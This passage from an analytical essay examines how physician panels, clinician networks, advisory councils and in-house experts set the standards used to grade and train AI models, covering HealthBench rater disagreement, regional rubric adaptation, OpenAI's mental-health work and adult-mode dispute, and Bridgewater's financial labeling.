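| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else about the answer, the conversation and the physician's reaction to them |

The physician share corresponds to a standard deviation of 6 to 7 percentage points. A physician who was that much more lenient than average would pass about 82% of cases, compared with 76% for a typical colleague. The criteria differed much more, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. Seven physicians graded noticeably differently from the rest, but excluding their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

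Part of the residual that Borgohain and Mariathas treat as noise in the physicians' judgments comes from differences between the answers being judged. Their model has no term for the individual case, so if two physicians both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one, the difference between those answers ends up in the residual even though the physicians agree.

The published figures allow a rough correction. When pairs of raters disagree on a share *d* of yes-or-no items, disagreement accounts for a variance of *d* ÷ 2. Here *d* is about 0.22, so disagreement accounts for 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or about 61%. Of the 81.8% residual, just under 60 points come from physicians reacting differently to the same case, and about 23 come from differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

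The correction does not change the finding about leniency, since consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians account for only about 4% of the disagreement. When two doctors disagree about an answer on chest pain, it is therefore unlikely to be because one is consistently stricter. They may well swap sides on the next answer, and replacing one with another member of the same panel would change the overall results very little.

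The other explanations that Borgohain and Mariathas tested accounted for little of the disagreement. The criterion the physicians were applying explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about emergency referrals (25.8% of cases) than about whether an answer hedged appropriately (19.2%), so a question like the one about chest pain falls in one of the more disputed areas.

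### Missing information and medical ambiguity

The clearest pattern concerned what the user had left out. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty in each conversation. Some conversations lacked information that the user could have supplied, or used unclear wording. Others were uncertain because medicine itself has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases with these labels:

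| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

An odds ratio of 2.55 means the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as in conversations with no uncertainty, probably because physicians fill in missing details differently. If a user mentions chest pain but not their age, one physician may picture a 25-year-old after a heavy meal and another a 60-year-old smoker.

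Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most disagreement would remain even if the conversations were better written. Supplying the missing information could still be worthwhile. If its absence causes the extra disagreement, supplying it would reduce the disagreement rate in these cases from about 19% to about 13%.

The result for medical ambiguity does not show that doctors agree on how to handle ambiguous cases. The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion that others had already written, not choosing a treatment. Two doctors who would treat the same patient differently can easily agree that an answer admitted the uncertainty. The data also cover only the consensus criteria, so an issue was unlikely to appear if physicians could not agree on a criterion for it.

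### What agreement within a panel cannot show

Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two physician graders. Most disagreements are therefore one against one, and the data cannot show whether they reflect a rare view or an even split in the profession. A disagreement rate of 22.5% could arise if 13% of physicians dissented on every case, or if physicians were evenly split on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. A vote would usually give the majority's answer in the first situation, but in the second the result would be close to random in nearly half the cases.

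No physician graded the same case twice, and some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would have changed their own minds a week later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging more grades would remove much of the disagreement if HealthBench's physicians were that inconsistent, but it would only hide the disagreement if they held firm but different views.

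The low figure for individual leniency also does not measure bias that all the physicians share. If all 186 were too quick to approve of sending people to hospital, each would pass more of the answers that recommend it, but the physician share could still be 2.4% because this bias would not make them differ from one another. To detect it, someone would have to compare the panel with other doctors or with outside evidence. OpenAI released the physicians' grades under anonymous codes, and Borgohain and Mariathas did not compare physicians from different countries.

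The same problem affects the AI judge, GPT-4.1. OpenAI concluded that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. In *Position*, an argument for judging medical AI by patients' outcomes, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) examined 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 66% of cases. Nobody had independently established which judgments were correct, so the same data could mean that GPT-4.1 was 66% accurate and the physicians about 88%, or that GPT-4.1 was 100% accurate and the physicians about 79%.

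Both physicians found a factual error in 451 of the answers, and GPT-4.1 passed 246 of those, or 55%. This is hard to see in its overall agreement because most answers were acceptable. A developer who used GPT-4.1 as the judge in training would often reward answers that both physicians had rejected.

### Whose medicine the criteria describe

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object to the use of expert opinion itself, which they argue "risks codifying regional biases" and the quirks of individual clinicians. Their examples come from Africa, where they find that HealthBench underrepresents neglected tropical diseases and that its criteria can conflict with the guidelines local clinicians follow. An article on the website The Living Library gives the example of a community nurse seeing a feverish child. The nurse follows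 the local health ministry's protocol, which may have little in common with what a doctor in a richer country would do.

HealthBench's panel came from 60 countries, with an average of about four physicians per country. These figures do not show how many physicians came from any one country, or who wrote the criteria for a user in Kenya.

Japanese researchers have gone furthest in testing how well the criteria apply in other countries. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, translated all 5,000 conversations and used a language model to assess whether the conversations and their grading material would suit Japan. The model rated 82.1% of the conversations, but only 39.1% of the grading material, as suitable without changes. It rated 57.1% of the grading material as needing adjustment and 3.8% as unusable.

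The last three figures, which Hisada and colleagues present as shares of criteria, are probably shares of whole rubrics. The counts add up to 5,000, which is the number of conversations and far below the number of criteria. A rubric with one foreign hotline number would then count as needing adjustment even if its other ten criteria were fine. No Japanese doctor checked the sorting.

Some of the mismatches were cultural. One rubric on diet for type 2 diabetes listed tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt as protein sources, and the AI judge failed an answer that suggested tofu and natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans. Other mismatches could be dangerous. A rubric on psoriasis accepted short-term, unsupervised use of clobetasol, a powerful steroid available only on prescription in Japan.

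In the follow-up, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), eight Japanese physicians revised and reviewed Japanese versions of 79 consultations that a language model had drafted. About a third of the criteria in the final version (335 of 1,022) contained changes specific to Japan. The researchers deliberately mixed conversations that seemed to need different amounts of adaptation, so that share is not an estimate for all of HealthBench.

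They then graded the same answers from 18 models with both the translated criteria and the adapted ones. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, and on 25.5% of those with changes specific to Japan. Regrading unchanged criteria altered 7.3% of verdicts, so somewhat more than half of the 17.7% probably reflects the new wording.

One of the consultations was about acute chest pain. The original user wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, and the translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of 54 answers written for a Japanese user met that criterion. After the physicians replaced the number with Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 met it. The score of one answer, which told the user to call 119 and not to drive, rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

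This supports Mutisya and colleagues less than it first appears to. The Brazilian number was correct for a Brazilian user, so the physician who wrote that criterion was paying attention to place, and the mistake came from applying it elsewhere. But the translated rubric also deducted points from the same answer for not telling the user to take aspirin while waiting, and the adapted one did not. That difference reflects medical practice, the kind of regional habit Mutisya and colleagues have in mind.

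Adapting the criteria raised the average score by less than 3 percentage points and left the order of the 18 models much the same. A hospital that used the translated test only to choose a model would probably make a similar choice with the adapted one. A developer who used the translated test to train a model for Japanese users would have a bigger problem, because each criterion that didn't suit Japan would reward the wrong advice.

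More than a third of the problems that the Japanese team corrected were mistakes in the original rubrics and had nothing to do with Japan. A careful second reader from any country could have caught them. One criterion deducted 8 points for giving good first-aid instructions. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advising the patient to stop a medicine, apparently because different physicians had written the two criteria and nobody had reconciled them.

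Such a check is affordable. The Japanese physicians spent about an hour on each case, and their fees totaled roughly 860,000 yen. At the same rate, revising all 5,000 conversations for one country would take physicians about 5,000 hours and cost around 54 million yen.

### Guidelines instead of opinions

Mutisya and colleagues propose tying rewards to clinical practice guidelines, which are medical bodies' recommendations for diagnosing and treating a condition. Every criterion would cite a passage in a particular edition of a guideline. Its weight would depend on how certain the evidence is under GRADE, a widely used rating system for medical evidence. Rules would allow local circumstances to override a recommendation, and developers would add information about patients' outcomes as it became available.

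*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, reports that the proposal drew on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines and that the researchers did not test it. Others have since built something similar. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical criterion to a record of the organisation, year, version and exact passage behind it, drawn from about 40,000 documents.

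Generating rubrics from guidelines has a clear advantage over HealthBench's approach. If a criterion cites a dated passage, a critic can look it up, dispute it or notice that it has expired. *GAPS* (2025), which also generates rubrics from guidelines, criticizes HealthBench's physicians for setting weights without explaining why one point matters more than another.

But expert panels also write guidelines, though often under rules on conflicts of interest. In the evidence-traceable benchmark, the second tier of sources is professional consensus statements, and the third includes textbooks. A developer who replaces a company's panel with a medical society's may gain a more careful process and a public record, but still has to decide which society to trust. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) compares 82 pairs of American and international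 editions of one medical reference work, *BMJ Best Practice*, to test whether models adjust to regional differences. Even the international edition mainly reflects wealthy health systems.

Kenya illustrates both sides of the argument. The Living Library reports a study that found more than 90 clinical guidelines in use in Kenyan primary care. Foreign physicians would be unlikely to know them, which supports Mutisya and colleagues. But a developer would need someone to choose among them.

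Guidelines leave many individual cases open as well. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. Her swelling was a side effect of one drug, diltiazem, and the second drug she took to reduce it, furosemide, was worsening her potassium deficiency. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and cut the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, recommended more furosemide in an answer it described as "guideline-directed". Heart failure guidelines do not usually cover retracing a chain of earlier prescriptions. Kaul and Khurshid chose the case to make their point, so it does not show how often this happens.

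Kaul and Khurshid would prefer to judge treatment advice by what happened to real patients. Outcome data could correct a mistake that every panel member shared or that had been written into a guideline. It could show how often chest pain like the user's turned out to be a heart attack, but not how much risk is acceptable. They accept that people remain the final judges of matters such as empathy and ethics.

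### The dispute over specialist medical tools

In June 2026 the journal *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that compared general chatbots with specialist medical tools. On 500 HealthBench questions, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. OpenEvidence scored 62.6% and UpToDate Expert AI, another tool for clinicians, 61.3%.

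A reviewer criticised the first version of the study for "unavoidable epistemic circularity", according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. OpenAI had written the test, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The reviewer argued that this would favour OpenAI's models even if they had never seen the questions, because the company's idea of a good answer had influenced the test, the grader and the model being tested.

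The researchers responded by replacing GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three AI judges from different companies. They also created a new test from 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's own GPT system. Twelve American physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written each one. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. The reviewer replied that some circularity remained, because the AI judges were grading their own answers as well as those of other systems. The researchers then agreed to call the physicians' ratings their primary evidence and HealthBench supplementary.

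The figures partly support the reviewer. GPT led Gemini by almost 9 points on HealthBench, but the physicians rated it slightly lower, at 3.54 against 3.62. The questions were different and the small gap in the physicians' ratings was not statistically significant, but a bias in HealthBench toward OpenAI's own model would produce this pattern. It would not explain why Gemini and Claude also beat the specialist tools by at least 14 points.

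OpenEvidence offered another explanation. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes its complaint that HealthBench scores answers "largely based on arbitrary/subjective stylistic choices". The company's example was an answer that scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. A header might be a reasonable requirement if the user had asked for an email, but including one doesn't demonstrate medical knowledge. Kucharski also points out that OpenEvidence had earlier advertised a perfect score on the American medical licensing exam, so it had not always been sceptical of benchmarks.

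The reviewer had asked whether the researchers could make the answers equal in length or format. They declined, saying that layout and length affect how useful an answer is to a busy clinician. That is a fair reason if the aim is to compare finished products, but it means neither test can separate better medicine from better presentation.

The physicians' ratings are inconclusive. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the specialist tools, but they agreed poorly on individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20). Averaging such scattered ratings can produce a stable ranking, but the physicians may have shared a bias towards a certain style. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher interviewed in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), suggested that general models benefit from being more fluent and conversational. If all 12 physicians liked fluent answers, that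 would partly explain why they all favoured the general models.

OpenEvidence also said the models had probably seen the public test questions in training, and called for the journal to retract the study. It accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had been refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

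A later study, which Spichak also reports, reached the opposite result. Physicians who did not know which system had written each answer preferred OpenEvidence to the general models. OpenEvidence had helped design and run the data collection and had paid the physicians, and most of the questions came from its own users. Physicians in the NYU study also judged the answers blind, but the questions in that study came from users of a GPT system, one of the competing products.

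### What HealthBench Professional changed

OpenAI released a second test, HealthBench Professional, in 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of health tests which includes the new test, describes it as 525 conversations between clinicians and a model, each with its own physician-written rubric. It measures how well a model helps professionals, while much of the original HealthBench concerned members of the public. Its scoring adjusts for the length of an answer, which addresses part of the complaint about style.

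The source of the standard did not change. Kaul and Khurshid found no data on patients' outcomes in the new test either. They counted 1,135 criteria, about two per conversation, and estimated that 86% of those about clinical facts or decisions were based directly on a passage in a guideline or similar document. Most of the links that Mutisya and colleagues want may therefore be fairly easy to add, and they would show readers which criteria are based on the physicians' opinion alone.

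The same estimate suggests that physicians write criteria differently from how they practise. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap is probably error or outdated knowledge, and some is doctors adjusting care to individual patients. A panel that writes down the official recommendation leaves out both the mistakes and the adjustments.

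Physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, against 60.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Dawan Africa's *AI outperformed doctors on a medical exam. Africa should be paying attention*. A model can evidently meet the panel's written criteria more fully than physicians do, but without outcome data, the test can't show whether patients would be better off with the model's advice.

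## Mental health crises: OpenAI's clinicians and its advisory council

The physicians behind HealthBench came from a standing network that OpenAI also called on in 2025 to help change how ChatGPT responds to people who are suicidal, delusional or heavily attached to the chatbot. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its users each week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so that would be about 1.35 million people.

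The clinicians in OpenAI's network wrote and graded answers, so their opinions could influence the model through training. OpenAI also appointed eight researchers and clinicians to a council on well-being, which advised it on products. It kept working on one of those products after all eight members had reportedly opposed it.

### Who set the standard

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, on 3 October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the work, which covered severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company defined the possible harms, began to measure them, reviewed its definitions and policies with outside experts, changed the model and the product, and measured again.

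OpenAI wrote the definitions itself, in guides it calls taxonomies. These describe the features of a sensitive conversation and what the model should and should not do in one. OpenAI chose to begin with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and the clinicians it consulted endorsed that choice. But experts have less influence when they review a finished list than when they write it, since a problem missing from the list may never come up. A month before the October update, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it was still recruiting clinicians who specialised in eating disorders and substance use, and neither topic was among the update's three subjects. OpenAI has not reported whether the outside review changed any of its definitions.

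The expert pool was the Global Physician Network, nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on the update, each doing one or more of four things:

- writing ideal answers to prompts about mental health
- analysing the model's answers from a clinical point of view
- rating the safety of answers from different models
- giving general advice on OpenAI's approach

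A psychologist who gave one round of general advice therefore counts the same toward the figure of 170 as a psychiatrist who rated hundreds of answers. The figure does not show how many people judged any particular answer.

The clinicians' own standard entered most directly through the ideal answers, which showed the model a clinician's choice of words and priorities. It is less clear whose standard their ratings reflect. OpenAI reports that they judged answers "desirable or undesirable", but not whether they relied on their own clinical sense or the company's guides. If they used the guides, a good rating would partly mean that the model had followed OpenAI's instructions.

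OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. The company had written the guides itself, though clinicians had reviewed them.

### Three sets of results

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests and estimated the change in real conversations. The third row of this table shows the automated scores converted to the same form as the other percentages.

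| | Severe symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
| Automated test: compliant answers, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Automated test: fall in non-compliant answers | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Real conversations: estimated fall in non-compliant answers since August | 65% | 65% | 80% |

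All the figures point to an improvement, but the clinicians' results and the automated scores can't be compared directly. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August. If the August model was already better than GPT-4o at handling suicidal users, the clinicians' 52% would include progress made before the update. To make the results comparable, clinicians would have to grade the August model, or the automated tests would have to include GPT-4o.

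The measures differ too. Clinicians decided whether an answer was desirable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement published the same day, describes automated tests in which AI judges checked only that an answer contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. Its scores for mental health and emotional reliance match those in the table, so the table's scores apparently come from these tests. A cold, vague or unhelpful answer can pass such a check, though a clinician might well call it undesirable.

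OpenAI built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling badly. That is a sensible way to find faults, but it gives the older model a low score and leaves plenty of room for improvement. Scores rose less on the supplement's other self-harm tests, which OpenAI already had. They went from 87% to 93% where users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89% where users asked for instructions. The choice of cases may explain why the automated tests show the smallest improvement on self-harm, where the clinicians saw the largest.

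Neither document reports how often the AI judges agreed with clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of a different safety test, shows why that figure matters. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave almost identical grades across five runs, with a reliability of 0.98 out of 1. Yet it was stricter than the clinicians in their most common disagreement, rating the chatbot's behaviour "high potential for harm" where they had rated it "best practice". OpenAI's judges might likewise be stricter than its clinicians, or more lenient, even if their grades are consistent.

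### How much the clinicians agreed

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, and calls this "fair" reliability. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends on the share of answers they rated desirable. If they rated half of the answers desirable, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is between 0.42 and 0.54. If they rated three quarters desirable, chance agreement rises to 62.5% and kappa falls to about 0.23 to 0.39.

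OpenAI's post does not give the rate needed to choose between these. The word "fair" is a slight hint, because it means 0.21 to 0.40 on a scale that researchers often use for kappa, but OpenAI may have meant it in the everyday sense.

The same missing rate would show how good the new model's answers were. Suppose the clinicians graded equal numbers of answers about severe symptoms from GPT-4o and the new model. If half of all those answers were desirable, a 39% fall means that GPT-4o gave undesired answers 62% of the time and the new model 38%. If three quarters were desirable, the figures are 31% and 19%. Chance would be unlikely to explain either gap. In both cases, clinicians would have objected to far more of the new model's answers than the 8% that failed the automated test, though the two tests probably used different conversations.

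OpenAI also does not say which subject had the lowest agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) suggests it could be suicide. In that study, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four chatbots to invented mental health prompts, using the same rubric and instructions to score each answer on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. On one factor they agreed less than they would have by chance. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention-deficit disorder.

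HealthBench's physicians rarely differed in how strict they were overall, but these psychiatrists did, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One prioritized safety, one keeping the patient engaged, and one the patient's culture.

To see how averaging affects such differences, suppose a user writes that they have been thinking about dying and asks not to be sent to a helpline. Answer 1 gives the helpline number anyway, while Answer 2 continues the conversation with a question about what has happened.

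| Psychiatrist's priority | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | 2 |
| Engagement | 2 | 5 |
| Culture | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.33 |

Two people's strong and opposite views cancel out, so the third psychiatrist's mild preference decides which answer training would reward. If that psychiatrist leaned slightly the other way, the model would learn to keep talking.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve this kind of disagreement. Three psychiatrists are enough to show that the disagreement exists, but too few to show how common each approach is in the profession, and one unusual rater could account for much of the gap. The psychiatrists also judged single replies without the history, voice or body language they normally rely on. But the factual part of the task is hard even with a patient in the room. Jafari and colleagues cite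 a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance.

### When to send a user to other people

Under OpenAI's standard, the model should steer distressed users towards friends, family and professionals. In one of its sample conversations, a user says they like talking to AI more than to "real people". The model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to the good things people provide, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. OpenAI's guide treats attachment as a concern when a user shows signs of an exclusive bond with the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. By that definition, about 0.15% of users show possible signs of heightened attachment each week.

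Clinicians can recognise when somebody has stopped seeing friends or turning up to work. It is harder to judge how much of a loss that is for a person who already had few friends and finds the chatbot a comfort. Two clinicians could agree on all the facts of that person's life and still disagree about when relying on the chatbot becomes unhealthy, because that depends on how much company from a machine is worth.

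Ajmani and Nguyen (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected accounts from 53 people who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. The users had often turned to the chatbot because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. The experts considered human contact an essential step in managing a crisis, but advising users who fear being a burden to talk to a friend means recommending what they were avoiding.

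Ajmani and Nguyen look for common ground in a psychological theory that people change in stages, from not considering a change, to preparing for it, to acting. On this view, a chatbot should calm the user, steer them away from harming themselves and make them readier to contact someone, even if they aren't ready yet. The chatbot would still give human contact the priority the experts want, but wouldn't demand it in the first reply. The users' accounts explain why people turn to chatbots, but can't show whether the chatbots helped, particularly since people who came to serious harm were less likely to answer a survey.

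Better evidence would not entirely settle the matter. Suppose giving a helpline number in every reply led 50 users in 1,000 to seek help they would otherwise have gone without, and another 100 to close the conversation feeling dismissed. A developer would still have to decide whether the benefit outweighed the harm. Jafari and colleagues note that a flat refusal to engage can itself feel invalidating to a person in crisis. Specialists have not settled the question either. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* describes a workshop at OpenAI's office where AI companies, mental health organisations and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts discussed whether chatbots should keep talking to users in crisis, and whether they should do more than provide links to helplines.

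OpenAI has since had to make similar choices about memory. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next. Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network advised on when the model should write a note and how long to use it. Their experience of how long a crisis can last is relevant, but clinical training does not determine how much weight a user's wishes deserve. A user who mentioned suicide last week may want extra care today or may want the chatbot to forget it.

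OpenAI lists user research among the ways it learns where risks arise, but it describes only clinicians as writing or grading the answers.

The company also has a commercial interest in where it draws these lines. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that a safe chatbot would have to be less engaging and less flattering, which would make it less attractive to users and much less profitable. OpenAI's update moved in that direction by discouraging exclusive attachment. The company's plans for erotic conversations raised the conflict between safety and profit more sharply.

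### The well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI announced its council, whose members it chose itself, on 14 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company had already been consulting many of the members informally, for example on parental controls and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It then widened its search to psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers.

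Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the council's eight original members: David Bickham, Mathilde Cerioli, Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen, David Mohr, Andrew Przybylski and Robert Ross. Several study how technology affects children and teenagers. OpenAI's descriptions of six of the eight do not mention suicide prevention, although suicide was one of the main subjects of its safety work at the time. In *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT*, ICT&health questioned whether the company was doing enough to address the risks to vulnerable users. By May 2026 the clinician network included experts in suicide prevention and self-harm, but they advised on how the model should respond, not on the company's broader approach to well-being.

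Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that when people objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, known as adult mode, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the feature. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company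 told the council that it intended to go ahead.

Some evidence supported the concern about minors. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one point mistaken about 12% of under-age users for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that rate would have let in up to 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

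OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in early 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying it had higher priorities, and on 26 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Sriram, summarising that report for Reuters, wrote that OpenAI wanted to focus on core products and that employees and investors were concerned about the effect of sexualised AI on society. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also cited pressure from advisers. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said it wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

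OpenAI had put ChatGPT's adult mode on hold without ruling it out. In September 2026, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in place, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Consulting a panel and being bound by it

A company that consults a panel takes its advice but makes the decision itself. The panel binds the company if its verdict is final, or if the company has accepted some consequence for overruling it, such as having to publish its reasons. OpenAI has been open that it only consults its council. When it announced the council, it wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", and it had made the same point in September.

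The council's eight members unanimously opposed adult mode, a subject squarely within their remit, but OpenAI still planned to proceed. It stopped about two months later. The council may have contributed to that decision, since OpenAI now says it wants research on the emotional attachment the members had warned about. But employees and investors also objected, the age checks were unreliable, and the company was cutting other projects in the same week. These accounts do not show whether the council's opposition alone would have been enough.

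There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with OpenAI. Users, courts and regulators can hold the company responsible for what it releases, and a binding vote would let it blame the council. Users also didn't choose the council's eight members. The members' expertise helped with some of their objections, which were predictions about dependence and age checks. But whether adults should be free to accept the risk of dependence is a value judgment, and Altman's remark about moral police applies there to a council as much as to a company.

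But Altman's remark does not explain why OpenAI should make the choice with so little outside scrutiny. The public learned of the council's opposition from a newspaper, not from OpenAI. The company could have kept the final say and still published the council's advice, with a written reply explaining why it disagreed. Users and parents would then have known that every adviser had objected.

Each ideal answer from the clinicians who graded responses could affect the model's behaviour without a meeting or a vote, so a little-known psychologist may have changed more conversations than the council did. But OpenAI decided which answers to use and how much weight to give them. The company has since added its tests for mental health and emotional reliance to the safety checks it runs before releasing a model. This makes the standard harder to ignore, but OpenAI still writes the tests and decides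 what to do about a poor score.

The council has also shrunk. By June 2026 its page listed six members, without Johansen and Przybylski, although it kept its original date and called the six "this initial group". Johansen had moved to OpenAI. The company's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), published that August, names Johansen as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. OpenAI's page does not explain Przybylski's absence. The timing does not show that either left because of adult mode. Johansen may have more say over products as an employee than as an adviser, but no longer advises from outside the company.

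The American Psychological Association is in a stronger position than individual advisers, because OpenAI did not choose its leaders and the association can criticise the company without losing its standing. The partnership covers guidance for parents, resources for clinicians and meetings with teenagers, but OpenAI's announcement gives the association no power over what the company releases. Courts do have power over OpenAI, and in February 2026 the company reported that a court had combined several mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding in California and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

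## Finance: one firm's investors and advice for everyone

OpenAI's clinicians helped set a standard for people they would never meet. A company can also train a model on its own experts' judgments for those experts to use, which raises fewer questions about legitimacy. Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds, published such a project in June 2026. Its AI group, AIA Labs, trained the model with Tinker, a service from the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab.

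### What Bridgewater's investors want to read

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks from an investor's daily work:

- deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional
- deciding whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading
- deciding whether a research document helps answer an investor's question
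- telling reports that are all boilerplate from those that also contain new analysis, and finding where the new analysis ends
- finding where the boilerplate begins in a document
- finding where it begins in an email

Most careful readers could agree on where an email's boilerplate begins, but whether an article matters depends much more on who is reading. Bridgewater's investors judged a report on threatened Chinese tariffs relevant and an article about President Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant, although both touched on geopolitics and finance.

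Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and the researchers found many of the labels were wrong. Experts' time is expensive, so the team trained a model on the vendors' labels and tested it on the same documents. Whenever the model's answer differed from the label, an expert reviewed the document. This saved a lot of expert labour, but the experts would not have seen any mistakes the model had learned to repeat. The researchers do not report how many experts took part or how they settled disagreements.

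The table shows how often each model gave the same answer as Bridgewater's investors, averaged over the six tasks:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading commercial models, given only a plain statement of the task | about 50% |
| Best commercial model, with the best prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, an open model, before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after basic training | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the full training method | 84.7% |

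The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work, and only the fully trained model reached it. It made about 30% fewer errors than the best commercial model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run, though that figure leaves out the experts' time.

Detailed instructions from the experts raised the commercial models' scores from about 50% to the mid-70s, but software that searches for better prompts added nothing. The researchers think this is because a prompt conveys only the part of an expert's intuition that the expert can put into words, while a model can learn the rest from examples. A rubric has the same limitation, but a critic can read it and object to a specific item. That is much harder to do with a preference that a model has learned from thousands of labels.

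### When the firm is the user

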